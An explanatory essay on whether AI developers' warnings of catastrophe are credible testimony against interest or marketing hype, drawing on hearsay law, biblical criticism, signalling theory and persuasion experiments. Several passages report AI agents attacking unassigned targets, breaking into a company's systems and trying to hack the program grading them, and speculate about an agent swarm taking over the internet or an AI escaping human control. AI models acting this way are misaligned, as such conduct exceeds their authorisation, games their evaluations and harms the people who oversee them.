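# Do AI developers' warnings of catastrophe count as testimony against interest, or as hype?

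## What is in dispute when AI developers warn of catastrophe?

The heads of several frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence, say publicly that the technology could kill a great many people, or everyone. These developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their heads have issued such warnings while raising money, selling products and training stronger models.

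People disagree about how to treat AI developers' warnings that their own products could be catastrophic. Some think these warnings deserve unusual trust because developers seem to have every reason to keep quiet. Others think the warnings are part of the sales pitch. The dispute is mainly about evidence, specifically how much a developer's warning should change the mind of a listener who cannot check the technical case.

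Warnings of catastrophe from AI are older than any of the firms that now repeat them. Alan Turing, the British mathematician, predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), and the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning within the decade.

### The record

In February 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, published a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus with a long incubation period was more likely, but that it would probably leave survivors, while a machine might not. He wrote that surviving the machine's arrival "may not be possible" for humanity. In the companion post, *Machine intelligence,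 part 2*, he discussed the need for regulation and guessed that such a machine was still decades away. Altman co-founded OpenAI later that year.

The best-known warning is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The company heads who signed include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, many of them from outside the companies.

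Executives from Microsoft and Google signed the statement, but nobody from Meta did, according to an announcement posted the same day, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*. CIO Dive found no signatory from Amazon or Hugging Face, a startup that hosts AI models.

The sentence commits its signers to very little. It contains no probability, no date, and no call for a pause, a law or the withdrawal of a product. The Center for AI Safety said it was meant to open up discussion and to show people who took the most severe risks seriously how many others did too. A signature is therefore weak evidence of what any one signer expects to happen, and better evidence that the signer was willing to be publicly associated with a warning about extinction.

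Recent warnings are more specific. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Days earlier, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning of human extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that other prominent figures backed him. Amodei (2026) gave as his reasons that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. By his account, the agents attacked targets nobody had assigned them and tried to hack the program that graded their work. They did little harm, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and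 do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Eleven days later, Amodei and Altman addressed the United Nations Security Council. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Amodei told the council AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if managed poorly. Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI."

### What kind of catastrophe

ABC News sorts the doomsday scenarios into two kinds. In one, an AI that has improved itself past human ability ends up controlling people. In the other, a hostile state or a criminal group uses AI as a weapon, for instance to design and spread a disease. Loss of control does not require a malicious machine. In 2015 Altman described one that is indifferent to people and wipes them out while pursuing some other goal, because they are in the way or because it has a use for their resources. He compared this to washing one's hands,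 which nobody does out of ill will towards bacteria. The warnings also differ enormously in the scale of harm they predict. A botnet that costs the world hundreds of billions of dollars is a catastrophe by any ordinary standard, but it is far short of extinction. A listener can reasonably believe a company head's warning about the botnet without believing one about extinction.

### Two readings

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the UN Security Council that it could not ignore the speakers it had heard "because they are right". *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern AI, told the same meeting that AI companies admit catastrophic risks. The word "admit" suggests that the companies would rather not say so. On this reading, their warnings are testimony against interest, meaning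 statements that speakers expect to harm their own interests and so are unlikely to make unless they believe them. If a car maker announces that its brakes may fail, the most likely explanation is that it has seen them fail.

Critics read the same statements as advertising, because calling a machine dangerous implies that it is powerful, and customers are paying for power. An AI that could seize the internet could presumably also handle routine business tasks. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, wrote that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power", and that nobody can be sure its institutions are mature enough to wield it. An investor could take in the promise of power and ignore the warning. Many who make this charge use the word "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined for criticism of a technology that both relies on hype and adds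 to it.

AI developers who warn of catastrophe are also accused of seeking regulation that would benefit them. When Amodei called in June 2026 for mandatory testing of advanced models, Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of using frightening scenarios as a marketing ploy, or of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. Amodei wrote in his September essay that Anthropic's warnings and calls for regulation get it accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own.

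Both readings try to learn something from the speaker's interests, but they disagree about whether a warning harms those interests or serves them. A reader can also accept part of each. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that Amodei means what he says. He also thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the worry comes second to the business, because Amodei is not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf adds that nobody can read Amodei's essay neutrally. Someone who already trusts Amodei will find responsible leadership in it, and someone who thinks he is a huckster will find more hype. If that is right, closer reading will not settle much, and the useful evidence is how the warnings harm or benefit the speakers and what the speakers do afterwards.

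### What counts as an interest

In this argument, "interest" usually means money. For a company head, that includes the value of his shares, the next round of investment, sales, and the ability to hire. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that something similar sometimes happens with customers. He was writing about practices, not warnings, but presumably both contribute to a reputation for caution.

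Developers also have an interest in status. Someone who says that his industry may decide the fate of the species can get a hearing at the Security Council that a maker of accounting software would not. A warning can also increase or reduce a company's legal risk. Years later, a plaintiff can quote it to prove that the company knew of a danger, or the company can cite it to show an aggrieved investor that it disclosed the danger. Developers may also have an ideological stake in a view they have long held and defended. Someone who has told his friends since 2015 that AI is the most important thing in history would find it awkward to conclude that it is an ordinary product, whatever he earns.

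The least obvious interest is the wish to justify one's own work. Amodei says that whether to work in the field at all was a "haunting" early question for him. Part of his answer was that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build the technology, so a careful company could leave the world safer than it would otherwise be. This may well be correct, but it is also the answer a builder of AI most needs to justify the work, because the more dangerous the technology is in careless hands, the stronger the case for his own company.

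A single warning can serve one of these interests and damage another, for example by pleasing recruits while alarming the company's lawyers. Whether it goes against a developer's interest therefore depends on which interest is meant and how much it matters relative to the others. Interests can also shape what developers sincerely believe, as well as lead them to lie. Developers hoping for a sale may say something they don't believe, but the wish to think well of their work may change their beliefs, which they then repeat sincerely.

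### Belief, knowledge and truth

People arguing over these warnings often treat three separate questions as one: whether the speaker believes the warning, whether the speaker is in a position to know, and whether the warning is true.

Altman's 2015 post is some evidence that he believed his warnings, because he wrote it before he had an AI company to promote. His later record is harder to interpret. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have argued for years that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, an online supplement to their book, they note that when Altman addressed Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects as concerns, but left out the threat to humanity's existence. The omission is equally odd whether he sincerely ranked that threat first or thought that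 talk of extinction was good for business.

How well a speaker is placed to know depends on the claim. Anthropic's chief executive can see unreleased models and internal incident reports, so he is well placed to say that agents are already attacking things that nobody told them to attack. His access helps him less with his estimate that a swarm could take over the internet within a year, which is an extrapolation. A claim about extinction is further still from anything he has observed. People who have seen the newest models also tend to own shares in the companies that make them, so better knowledge often comes with a greater financial interest. In 2015 Altman had less to gain from the subject than he has now, but he also knew much less about it, and he wrote that it was very hard to know how close such machines were.

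Yudkowsky and Soares insist that executives' motives have no bearing on whether the warnings are true, since talk of danger may be profitable or ruinous without changing how AI will behave. They advise people to study the arguments about AI and ignore the press releases. This is good advice for readers able to judge those arguments, but most people can't, any more than they can check their own X-rays. For them, the speaker's beliefs and competence are part of the little evidence they have. Yudkowsky and Soares make some use of such evidence themselves when their page appeals to a Nobel laureate, the most cited living scientist and whistleblowers, all of whom matter there partly because of who they are and what they stand to gain.

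### How much a warning should move a listener

The likelihood ratio measures how strong a piece of evidence is. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a restaurant's fish is bad one day in ten, and a waiter tells a diner to avoid it. On bad days this waiter warns six diners in ten. On good days he warns one in twenty, because he has misheard the cook. The likelihood ratio of his warning is therefore 0.6/0.05, or 12. His warning raises the odds that the fish is bad from 1:9 to 12:9, a chance of about 57 per cent, so the diner should order something else.

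Suppose the restaurant now pays the waiter a bonus for every steak he sells. He still warns six in ten diners on bad days, but he also warns five in ten on good days. The ratio drops to 1.2, and the chance of bad fish after a warning is about 12 per cent, hardly more than the 10 per cent the diner started with.

The waiter's bonus does not change the condition of the fish. Even if he warned every diner every night, the ratio would fall only to 1, and the diner would learn nothing from the warning. Likewise, a critic who proves that AI companies would issue their warnings whatever the facts has given listeners a reason to disregard the warnings, but has not shown that AI is safe. An honest warning can also be uninformative. If the waiter takes no bonus but has never been in the kitchen, the diner can be certain that he means what he says and still learn nothing about the fish.

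For company heads, the dispute is mostly about the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is how often they would warn of catastrophe if the danger were not real. If warnings help sell their products, they would warn often anyway, and the ratio is close to 1, which makes a warning weak evidence of danger. If warnings frighten off customers and invite regulation, they would seldom warn without real danger, and the ratio is higher. Nobody can count how often they would do it, because there is only one AI industry and no harmless version to compare it with. Any estimate has to come from how much a warning helps or harms the person who gives it.

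## When does speaking against one's own interest make a statement more credible?

Courts face a similar problem with absent witnesses. US federal courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom that a lawyer offers as proof of what it asserts. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor explained why in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994). The absent speaker may have lied, misperceived events or misremembered them, and the listener may have misunderstood. A witness in court, by contrast, testifies under oath and faces cross-examination in front of the jury. Most people who read a chief executive's essay about AI are like a jury hearing hearsay, since they will never get to question the executive.

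### What the law lets in

Paragraph (b)(3) of *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, makes an exception for statements against interest. If the speaker is unavailable, the judge may admit a statement that a reasonable person in his position "would have made only if the person believed it to be true". The reason must be that, when he made it, the statement went strongly against his financial or property interests, or greatly exposed him to a lawsuit or prosecution.

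O'Connor traced the exception to the common-sense idea that people, even those who are not especially honest, tend not to incriminate themselves unless they think what they are saying is true. The listener therefore does not need to think well of the speaker, which makes the idea attractive to anyone who distrusts AI executives but still hopes to learn something from them.

People who borrow the exception for other arguments can easily forget its conditions. According to a North Carolina evidence guide on vLex, the speaker must have first-hand knowledge of what he describes, although this requirement is not in the rule's text. In a criminal case, if the statement exposes the speaker to prosecution, the judge must also find corroborating circumstances that clearly indicate it is trustworthy. The U.S. District Court for the District of Rhode Island's *Amendments to Federal Rules Effective December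 1, 2024* (2024) lists Rule 804 among the rules that changed that day. Judges must now consider any outside evidence for or against such a statement, as well as the circumstances in which the speaker made it. For example, the committee behind the change said that when a third party confesses to someone else's alleged crime, the judge should consider his motives and whether any evidence places him near the scene. A judge who admits the statement decides only that the jury may hear it, and the jurors can still disbelieve it.

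The federal rule covers money, property and legal liability. California's version, quoted in Wikipedia's *Declaration against interest*, also covers statements that risk making the speaker "an object of hatred, ridicule, or social disgrace". Altman's 2015 blog post about the end of humanity would be more likely to qualify under California's rule, because if he risked anything by writing it, he risked ridicule.

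*Williamson* concerned a confession that was only partly against the speaker's interest. A deputy sheriff stopped Reginald Harris on the highway and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in the trunk of his car. Harris told a federal drug agent that the cocaine belonged to Fredel Williamson, that he had got it from a Cuban, and that he was supposed to leave it in a dumpster that night. When the agent began arranging a delivery under police control, Harris admitted that he had made up the Cuban and the dumpster. He now said he was carrying the cocaine for Williamson, who had been driving ahead in another car and had seen the police search. Harris later refused to testify, so the agent told the jury what Harris had said, and the jury convicted Williamson.

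Harris incriminated himself by saying that he knew what was in the suitcases, which gave up his only possible defence. But six justices held that a judge may admit only those remarks in a confession that are individually self-incriminating, and most of what Harris said about Williamson did little to incriminate Harris. Those remarks may even have helped him, because minor offenders who help to catch more serious ones often get shorter sentences. O'Connor observed that mixing truth with falsehood is a very effective way to lie, especially when the truth seems persuasive because it incriminates the liar. In Harris's first story, the parts that did not incriminate him turned out to be false. The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back so that a lower court could go through the confession remark by remark.

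Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, with three colleagues, would have admitted none of Harris's statement. The police had caught him with the drugs, so his admissions added little to the case against him, and he used them to present himself as a minor figure working for someone else. Justice Anthony Kennedy, with two colleagues, thought the majority too strict. He would have admitted related remarks that were neutral, such as the bare name of an accomplice, and excluded those that served the speaker. If the speaker was probably seeking leniency, Kennedy would have excluded the whole statement. None of the nine justices would have accepted a self-serving claim just because it accompanied a confession.

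Context can also put a harmless-looking remark against the speaker's interest. O'Connor's example was "I hid the gun in Joe's apartment", which may not be a confession to any crime but could lead the police to a murder weapon. Similarly, a dry table showing how often an AI model disobeyed its testers might damage its maker more than a speech about extinction.

### Embarrassment as evidence

Historians of early Christianity apply a similar test, called the criterion of embarrassment. It treats stories as more likely to be authentic if they "would have embarrassed or created difficulty for the early Church", in the words of the biblical scholar John P. Meier, quoted in Bible Odyssey's *Criterion of Embarrassment*. Jesus's followers probably didn't invent such stories, because they had no reason to.

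Meier (1999), in *The Present State of the Third Quest for the Historical Jesus*, applied the criterion of embarrassment to Jesus's baptism. Christians believed that Jesus was sinless and superior to John the Baptist, yet John baptised him in a rite of repentance for sins. To show that this was awkward, Meier looked at how the gospel writers handled it. Matthew added a dialogue to stress Jesus's superiority. Luke put John in prison before mentioning the baptism and did not say who performed it. The fourth gospel omitted the baptism.

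A reader can run the same check on companies. If warnings of extinction embarrass them, we would expect them to tone the warnings down for the audiences that matter most. Altman fit that pattern in 2023, when he listed his concerns for Congress and did not mention the threat to humanity's existence, but not in 2026, when he spoke to the Security Council about losing control of the future.

Meier admitted that what seems embarrassing today may not have embarrassed the first Christians. Scholars long treated Jesus's cry from the cross, asking why God had forsaken him, as a prime example of an embarrassing saying. But the cry is the opening of Psalm 22, which Christian Jews would have recognised as an old and respected prayer of lament. Bible Odyssey describes a similar dispute about a story in Mark, in which Jesus uses saliva to heal a blind man and needs two attempts. Even if the story embarrassed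 Matthew and Luke, Mark may have valued it because the man's half-restored sight resembles the disciples' half-formed faith. Outsiders to the AI industry could make the same mistake when a company says its product might kill everyone. The statement sounds disastrous to them, but it may be ordinary, and possibly admired, among people who have discussed superhuman machines for twenty years.

Scholars have argued about criteria of this kind for at least forty years, according to the New Testament scholar Chris Keith. James McGrath defends the criterion of embarrassment in Patheos' *Criticism of Criteria*. He thinks historians often know enough about a period to say what would have embarrassed people. For example, followers who claimed that a man would restore King David's dynasty had good reason to be embarrassed by his crucifixion. But McGrath accepts that the criterion can show only that a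 story did not originate with the author who recorded it. The same limit applies to AI warnings. If a warning embarrasses a company, that is a reason to think its head did not invent the warning for the company's benefit, but he may still have picked it up from people who were wrong.

### Experts with something to gain

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between experts who contradict each other. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He argued that if a layperson has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the other, and nothing else to go on, the layperson is justified in trusting the second expert more.

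Goldman's main illustration was a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations and 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. The gap could arise without anybody lying, for example if companies mostly fund studies of drugs they expect to do well. Even so, an unfavourable report that a company paid for is rare enough to deserve attention, while a favourable one is close to what a reader would have expected anyway.

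Goldman stressed that interests can distort opinions people sincerely hold. Dean gives two examples in *Making Sense of Science*. Nuclear engineers who voiced any doubt about nuclear power risked putting themselves out of business, although Dean doesn't think they lied to the public. Men with prostate cancer quite often find that surgeons recommend surgery and radiologists recommend radiation.

A listener can use an expert's interest as evidence only if they know which claims it favors. The nuclear engineers clearly had an interest in playing down danger, but it is disputed whether AI developers gain from playing it down or up. Goldman also noted that both experts often have interests that compromise them. In the AI debate, a scholar who has built a career on arguing that claims about AI are exaggerated also has something to lose if the warnings turn out to be right.

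Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a layperson can get. Someone in 2000 could not check a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day could, and someone who keeps predicting eclipses correctly evidently knows something about them. Predictions of human extinction can't build this kind of track record, because nobody would survive to confirm a correct one. Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months is easier to check, although he said only that it could happen, so he would not necessarily be wrong if it didn't.

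*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues for giving up on Goldman's problem because laypeople who try to solve it will not reliably end up with better justified beliefs. That may well be right about choosing between two experts. But a voter who has to form a view on AI regulation still needs to decide how much weight to give a warning, and a rough estimate of the speaker's incentives is probably better than none.

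### Costly signals and cheap talk

Economists have worked out more exactly when we can learn something from what a speaker gives up. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence imagined employers who cannot tell able workers from less able ones. Suppose they pay 2 to workers they think able and 1 to everyone else. A year of education costs an able worker 0.5 in effort and money, and a less able worker 1, because he finds it harder. Employers pay the higher wage to anyone with a year and a half of education. That much education is worthwhile for an able worker, who gains 1 in pay at a cost of 0.75, but not for a less able worker, whose cost would be 1.5. Only able workers therefore study that long, so employers can tell the two apart even if the education taught them nothing useful.

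A costly signal of a belief is an act that is informative because it would be too expensive for someone who did not hold that belief. Spence's example depends on the difference between the two workers' costs. If the year and a half cost each of them 0.75, both would study and employers would learn nothing. Likewise, the expense of a warning is informative only if a company that saw no danger would not have thought it worth paying. A company might employ a large safety team because it fears its own models or because its customers expect one, and the salaries are the same either way.

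Cheap talk is a statement the speaker can make without penalty, whether or not it is true. Much of what company heads say in speeches and essays comes close to this, since nobody will punish them if the danger fails to appear. Cheap talk can still be informative. A traveller who asks a stranger which platform the train leaves from can usually believe the answer, because the stranger gains nothing by misleading him.

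Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) works out how much a speaker can credibly tell a listener whose interests differ from his. Suppose a danger lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely, and only the speaker knows the level. He always wants the listener to act as if the danger were 0.1 higher than it is. Each person's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the level the listener acts on and the level that person wants acted on. The speaker cannot credibly report the exact level, because the listener knows he would exaggerate. At most, he can credibly say whether the danger is below or above 0.3. The listener responds to "low" by acting on 0.15, the middle of the lower range, and to "high" by acting on 0.65, the middle of the upper range. When the danger is exactly 0.3, the speaker wants the listener to act on 0.4,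 which is equally far from both, so he has no preference between the two words. Below 0.3 he prefers to say "low", and above it "high", so the listener can believe him. If he wanted to add 0.25 or more, the listener could learn nothing from him.

In this example "low" is more precise than "high", because it narrows the danger to the bottom 30 per cent of the range, while "high" leaves the other 70 per cent open. So if AI developers gain from alarm, their statements that a particular danger is small may be more informative than their warnings that another is large. If they gain from calm, the warnings may be more informative.

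### A calculation for one speaker

The numbers in this example are invented. A listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a claim of catastrophic danger is true, and then hears a developer assert it. The table shows how much he should revise his estimate, depending on what he believes about the developer's incentives.

| What the listener believes | Chance of a warning if the claim is true | Chance of a warning if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the claim is true, after the warning |
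|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning costs the speaker | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 53% |
| Warning pays the speaker | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Each is equally likely | 0.45 | 0.215 | 2.1 | 19% |

The first two rows work like the waiter's warnings about the fish. In the bottom row, the listener does not know whether a warning hurts or helps the speaker, so he averages the chances of a warning, 0.3 with 0.6 and 0.03 with 0.4, then divides the first average by the second.

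The undecided listener ends up at 19 per cent, much closer to 14 than to 53, because speakers who profit from warnings give many more of them. If 1,000 speakers lose by warning and 1,000 gain, and the claim is true in a tenth of the cases in each group, then 57 of those who lose by it will warn, and 30 of them will be right. Of those who gain, 420 will warn, and only 60 will be right. So a listener who began by thinking it 50 per cent likely that the speaker profits from warning should, after hearing a warning, think it about 88 per cent likely.

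The calculation simplifies by assuming that whether warnings benefit the developer is unrelated to whether the danger is real. It also covers only one speaker, and adding others helps only to the extent that the same thing has not influenced them all. But it shows how much a modest suspicion of self-interest can reduce a speaker's credibility. With these numbers, the listener would have to be about 90 per cent sure beforehand that warning is against the developer's interest for the ratio to reach even 5, which would leave him roughly 35 per cent sure that the danger is real. It is therefore worth a good deal of effort to find out whether warnings benefit developers.

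### What persuades people

In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Walster, Aronson and Abrahams had people read one of several versions of a newspaper interview, in which either a criminal or a respected public official argued for stricter or more lenient courts. When the criminal asked for leniency, he persuaded nobody, and readers moved slightly the other way. When he argued against his own interest by asking for stricter courts, he was about as persuasive as the official. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* cites the experiment as evidence that people trust those who seem to have nothing to gain.

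The interview probably would not have harmed the criminal, since one man's opinion in a newspaper does not lengthen his own sentence. Readers were responding to the difference between what he said and what they expected a criminal to want, which can exist even when the speaker loses nothing by speaking.

In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) gave students a speech in which a political candidate attacked a company for polluting a river. Some students learned that the candidate had a business background, or that he was addressing the company's supporters. Others learned that he was an environmentalist, or that he was speaking to environmentalists. Students found the speech more persuasive and the candidate less biased when his position went against what they expected from his background or audience.

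The experiment separated two biases that a listener may suspect in a speaker. A speaker with a knowledge bias has a mistaken or one-sided view, and a speaker with a reporting bias knows better but does not say so. LibreTexts' *Persuasive Strategies Related to the Source* quotes the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, who points out that either bias makes the speaker an unreliable guide. A chief executive who tells nervous investors that AI could be catastrophic gives them some reason to think that he is not tailoring his views to please them, but no reason to think that he and his colleagues have not talked one another into those views.

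In the tactic lawyers call stealing thunder, a defence lawyer reveals the worst evidence against his own client before the prosecutor can. The psychologist Kipling Williams described it in Purdue News' *Prof explains courtroom persuasion strategies, trial tactics* (2005). Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle tested it on students acting as mock jurors in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (1993). In the criminal case, some students never learned a damaging fact about the defendant, some learned it from the prosecutor, and some heard it first from the defence. The fact hurt the defendant less when his own lawyer revealed it. The researchers' analysis suggested that the disclosure worked by making the defence more credible.

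The effect is unreliable. Kotowski, in a thesis on the subject, noted that earlier studies had often produced inconsistent findings. Dolnik, Case and Williams, in *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited* (2003), found that the effect disappeared when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the defence had used the tactic on them, even though the facts of the case stayed the same. Critics who call AI warnings a marketing ploy may cancel the effect for their audiences in the same way, whether or not they are right.

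All these experiments measured what persuades people. They could not measure whether the speakers were telling the truth, because the researchers wrote or chose the words. The same words were more convincing when the audience saw less reason for the speaker to say them, which gives a dishonest speaker a motive to seem disinterested. Advertisers noticed this long ago. A social psychology textbook from Macmillan describes a 1962 experiment by Walster and Festinger in which students who overheard a conversation were more likely to adopt the speakers' opinions if they thought the speakers did not know anyone was listening. It also describes companies that pay writers to pose online as delighted customers. The writers make typing errors on purpose to look like ordinary people.

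### Four questions to ask about a warning

A listener can judge whether a warning is testimony against interest by asking whether it harms the speaker's interests overall, whether the speaker foresaw that harm, whether they could have kept quiet, and whether they are in a position to know about the danger.

Speaking against one's own interest makes a statement more credible only if the speaker loses more than he gains by making it. Harris exposed himself to a long prison sentence, but he already faced one and could hope to shorten it by naming someone more important. An AI company has not spoken against its interest if its warning drives away a few timid customers but attracts several eager recruits. The loss must also fall on the person speaking. A founder who enjoys being a prophet may be glad to say things that his sales staff would rather he didn't.

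A statement that harms the speaker can be evidence of what he believes only if he expected the harm. This is why judges look at the speaker's interests at the time he made the statement. If a plaintiff one day uses Altman's 2015 post against OpenAI, the harm will be little evidence that he believed what he wrote, because he can hardly have weighed that risk for a company that did not yet exist.

A statement against interest reveals less when the speaker could not have stayed silent. A lawyer who "steals thunder" by disclosing damaging evidence first is telling the jury something it would have heard anyway. US companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose the significant risks of their business, so a warning in a prospectus may reflect the work of the company's lawyers more than the beliefs of its chief executive. Pressure can also produce a statement that is ruinous to the speaker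 and sincere, yet false. A social psychology textbook from Pearson recounts the case of Peter Reilly, who signed a detailed false confession to a murder a little more than 24 hours after it happened. He believed none of it when the questioning began, but his interrogators persuaded him that it was accurate. By the time he woke up in a cell the next day, he no longer believed it, but he could not convincingly take it back, and almost every official who dealt with the case went on believing it.

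Even a voluntary statement against the speaker's own interest is weak evidence if the speaker is badly placed to know whether it is true. This is presumably why courts want first-hand knowledge, and why California's rule requires "sufficient knowledge of the subject". Under its usual standard, a court could admit a developer's report of what its own models did in testing last month, but would have to exclude the developer's prediction of human extinction. Ordinary listeners can give an informed forecast some weight, but they should base that weight on the quality of the forecasting, which does not improve because the speaker has something to lose.

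### "We must be the ones to build it"

Some AI developers argue, in effect, that their product is dangerous and so they must be the ones to build it. Amodei's reason for working in the field is roughly this one, that a careful company could leave the world safer than it would otherwise be. Like Harris's statement, this argument is mixed. It combines an admission that the product is dangerous with the claims that somebody will build it anyway and that this company will be more careful than the others.

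Under the majority's rule in *Williamson*, a listener has to judge these statements one at a time. The admission of danger earns extra credit if it really harms the company's interests. The claim that somebody else would build the product is at best neutral. The claim to be more careful than the competition earns no extra credit, even right after a frank admission, because any company would like customers and legislators to believe it. Kennedy's looser rule might allow the claim about other builders, but it would still exclude the company's praise of itself.

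Ginsburg's view is harsher and probably fits this argument better. She thought Harris's admissions could not be trusted because they were too closely tied to his attempt to shift the blame. The company's argument depends on its product being dangerous, since a harmless one would not need an especially careful builder. An admission that the speaker needs for his own argument is not against his interest, at least while he is making that argument.

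The same company may admit the danger elsewhere without drawing such a conclusion. If it reports that its own model deceived its testers and that its engineers do not know how to prevent this, it is much harder to see how the company benefits, and the report deserves more weight than the argument. Amodei's main example in September was an attack by OpenAI's agents. Because he heads a rival company, his describing that attack is closer to naming Williamson than to confessing, although it also reflects badly on a kind of product that Anthropic sells.

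A company's claim to be more careful than its rivals may still be true. O'Connor noted that an accomplice's statements can sometimes be admitted under other rules, and the police had evidence against Williamson that did not depend on Harris's word. The suitcases bore the initials of Williamson's sister, and Williamson's name was on the car rental agreement. A listener who wants to know whether an AI company is careful should likewise look for evidence that does not depend on the company's word, such as a product it delayed or a test it let outsiders run.

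## What is criti-hype, and what would it show about AI warnings?

Vinsel introduced the word "criti-hype" in his February 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype*. He was annoyed with outside critics, many of them fellow academics, who in his view believed too much of what technology's promoters told them. He was not writing about companies that warn the public about their own products.

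### What Vinsel meant

Promoters of a new technology usually claim that it will transform society for the better. The critics Vinsel had in mind agreed that it would transform society, but for the worse. They "take press releases from startups and cover them with hellscapes", he wrote. He defined criti-hype as criticism "that both feeds and feeds on hype". It feeds on hype because the critic relies on the seller's account of what the product can do, and it feeds hype because readers who are frightened by the criticism also come to believe that the product works.

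One of Vinsel's examples was *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary in which former employees of technology companies describe how social media manipulates its users. Another was Shoshana Zuboff, a Harvard scholar who argues that companies collect data about people's behaviour to predict and steer it. Vinsel thought both credited the companies with more power over people's minds than the evidence supported. That power is also what the companies sell to advertisers. The writer Cory Doctorow began using Vinsel's word the same year. *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, by Belshaw, describes Doctorow's later complaint about the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, keeps promoting to investors. A critic who says that Facebook can make anybody buy anything may well encourage investors to put money into the company.

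Vinsel took the related idea of "wishful worries" from David Brock, another historian of technology. In a 2019 essay on content moderation, Brock defined them as "problems that it would be nice to have". Scientific American's *Premature Freak-Outs about Techno-Enhancement* repeats some of his examples, such as how people will fight boredom once biotechnology has greatly lengthened their lives, and how they will protect their privacy once machines make telepathy possible. Brock contrasted these with "actual agonies", such as ecological collapse and growing inequality.

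John Horgan, who wrote the Scientific American article, gives a good example of a worry that worked as an advertisement. In a 1993 bestseller, the psychiatrist Peter Kramer claimed that the antidepressant Prozac could make people "better than well", and feared that people who were always happy might not be fully human. Horgan guesses that many readers ignored the philosophy and wanted the pills. Prozac became one of the best-selling drugs of all time. Horgan says it worked no better than older antidepressants, which he thinks barely beat placebos, so Kramer was worrying about a much better drug than the one on sale.

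Vinsel found the same habit in government-funded research. The US agencies behind the Human Genome Project, launched in 1990 to read all of human DNA, set aside 3 to 5 per cent of its budget for studying its ethical, legal and social implications. Scholars could therefore earn a living by discussing futures that were much further off than the project's promoters implied. Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, brought more grants, and more scholars studied the social effects of a revolution that had mostly not happened. In AI, Vinsel's example was the AI Now Institute, a New York research group. Although it is very critical of the industry, it had repeated an estimate by McKinsey, a consultancy paid to advise companies on new technology.

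Vinsel argued that critics who chase imaginary problems neglect the ones people already have, and that repeating inflated claims lends them credibility. He insisted that technology carries real risks, but he objected to people worrying about what a product will do before they have checked whether it works.

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI regulation that builds on Brock's distinction, points to an alternative for the critics Vinsel describes. It concerns "Impossible AI", meaning products that will never be able to do what their makers claim, and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could treat such claims as deceptive. Critics who warn that a camera will expose workers' hidden emotions help to sell it, which they could avoid by showing that it cannot read emotions.

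According to *Start Where the Pain Is*, NEPC's summary of Vinsel's 2024 follow-up, he complained that progressive researchers publicly condemn the harms of technology and then study whichever emerging technology is most hyped, even if hardly anybody uses it yet.

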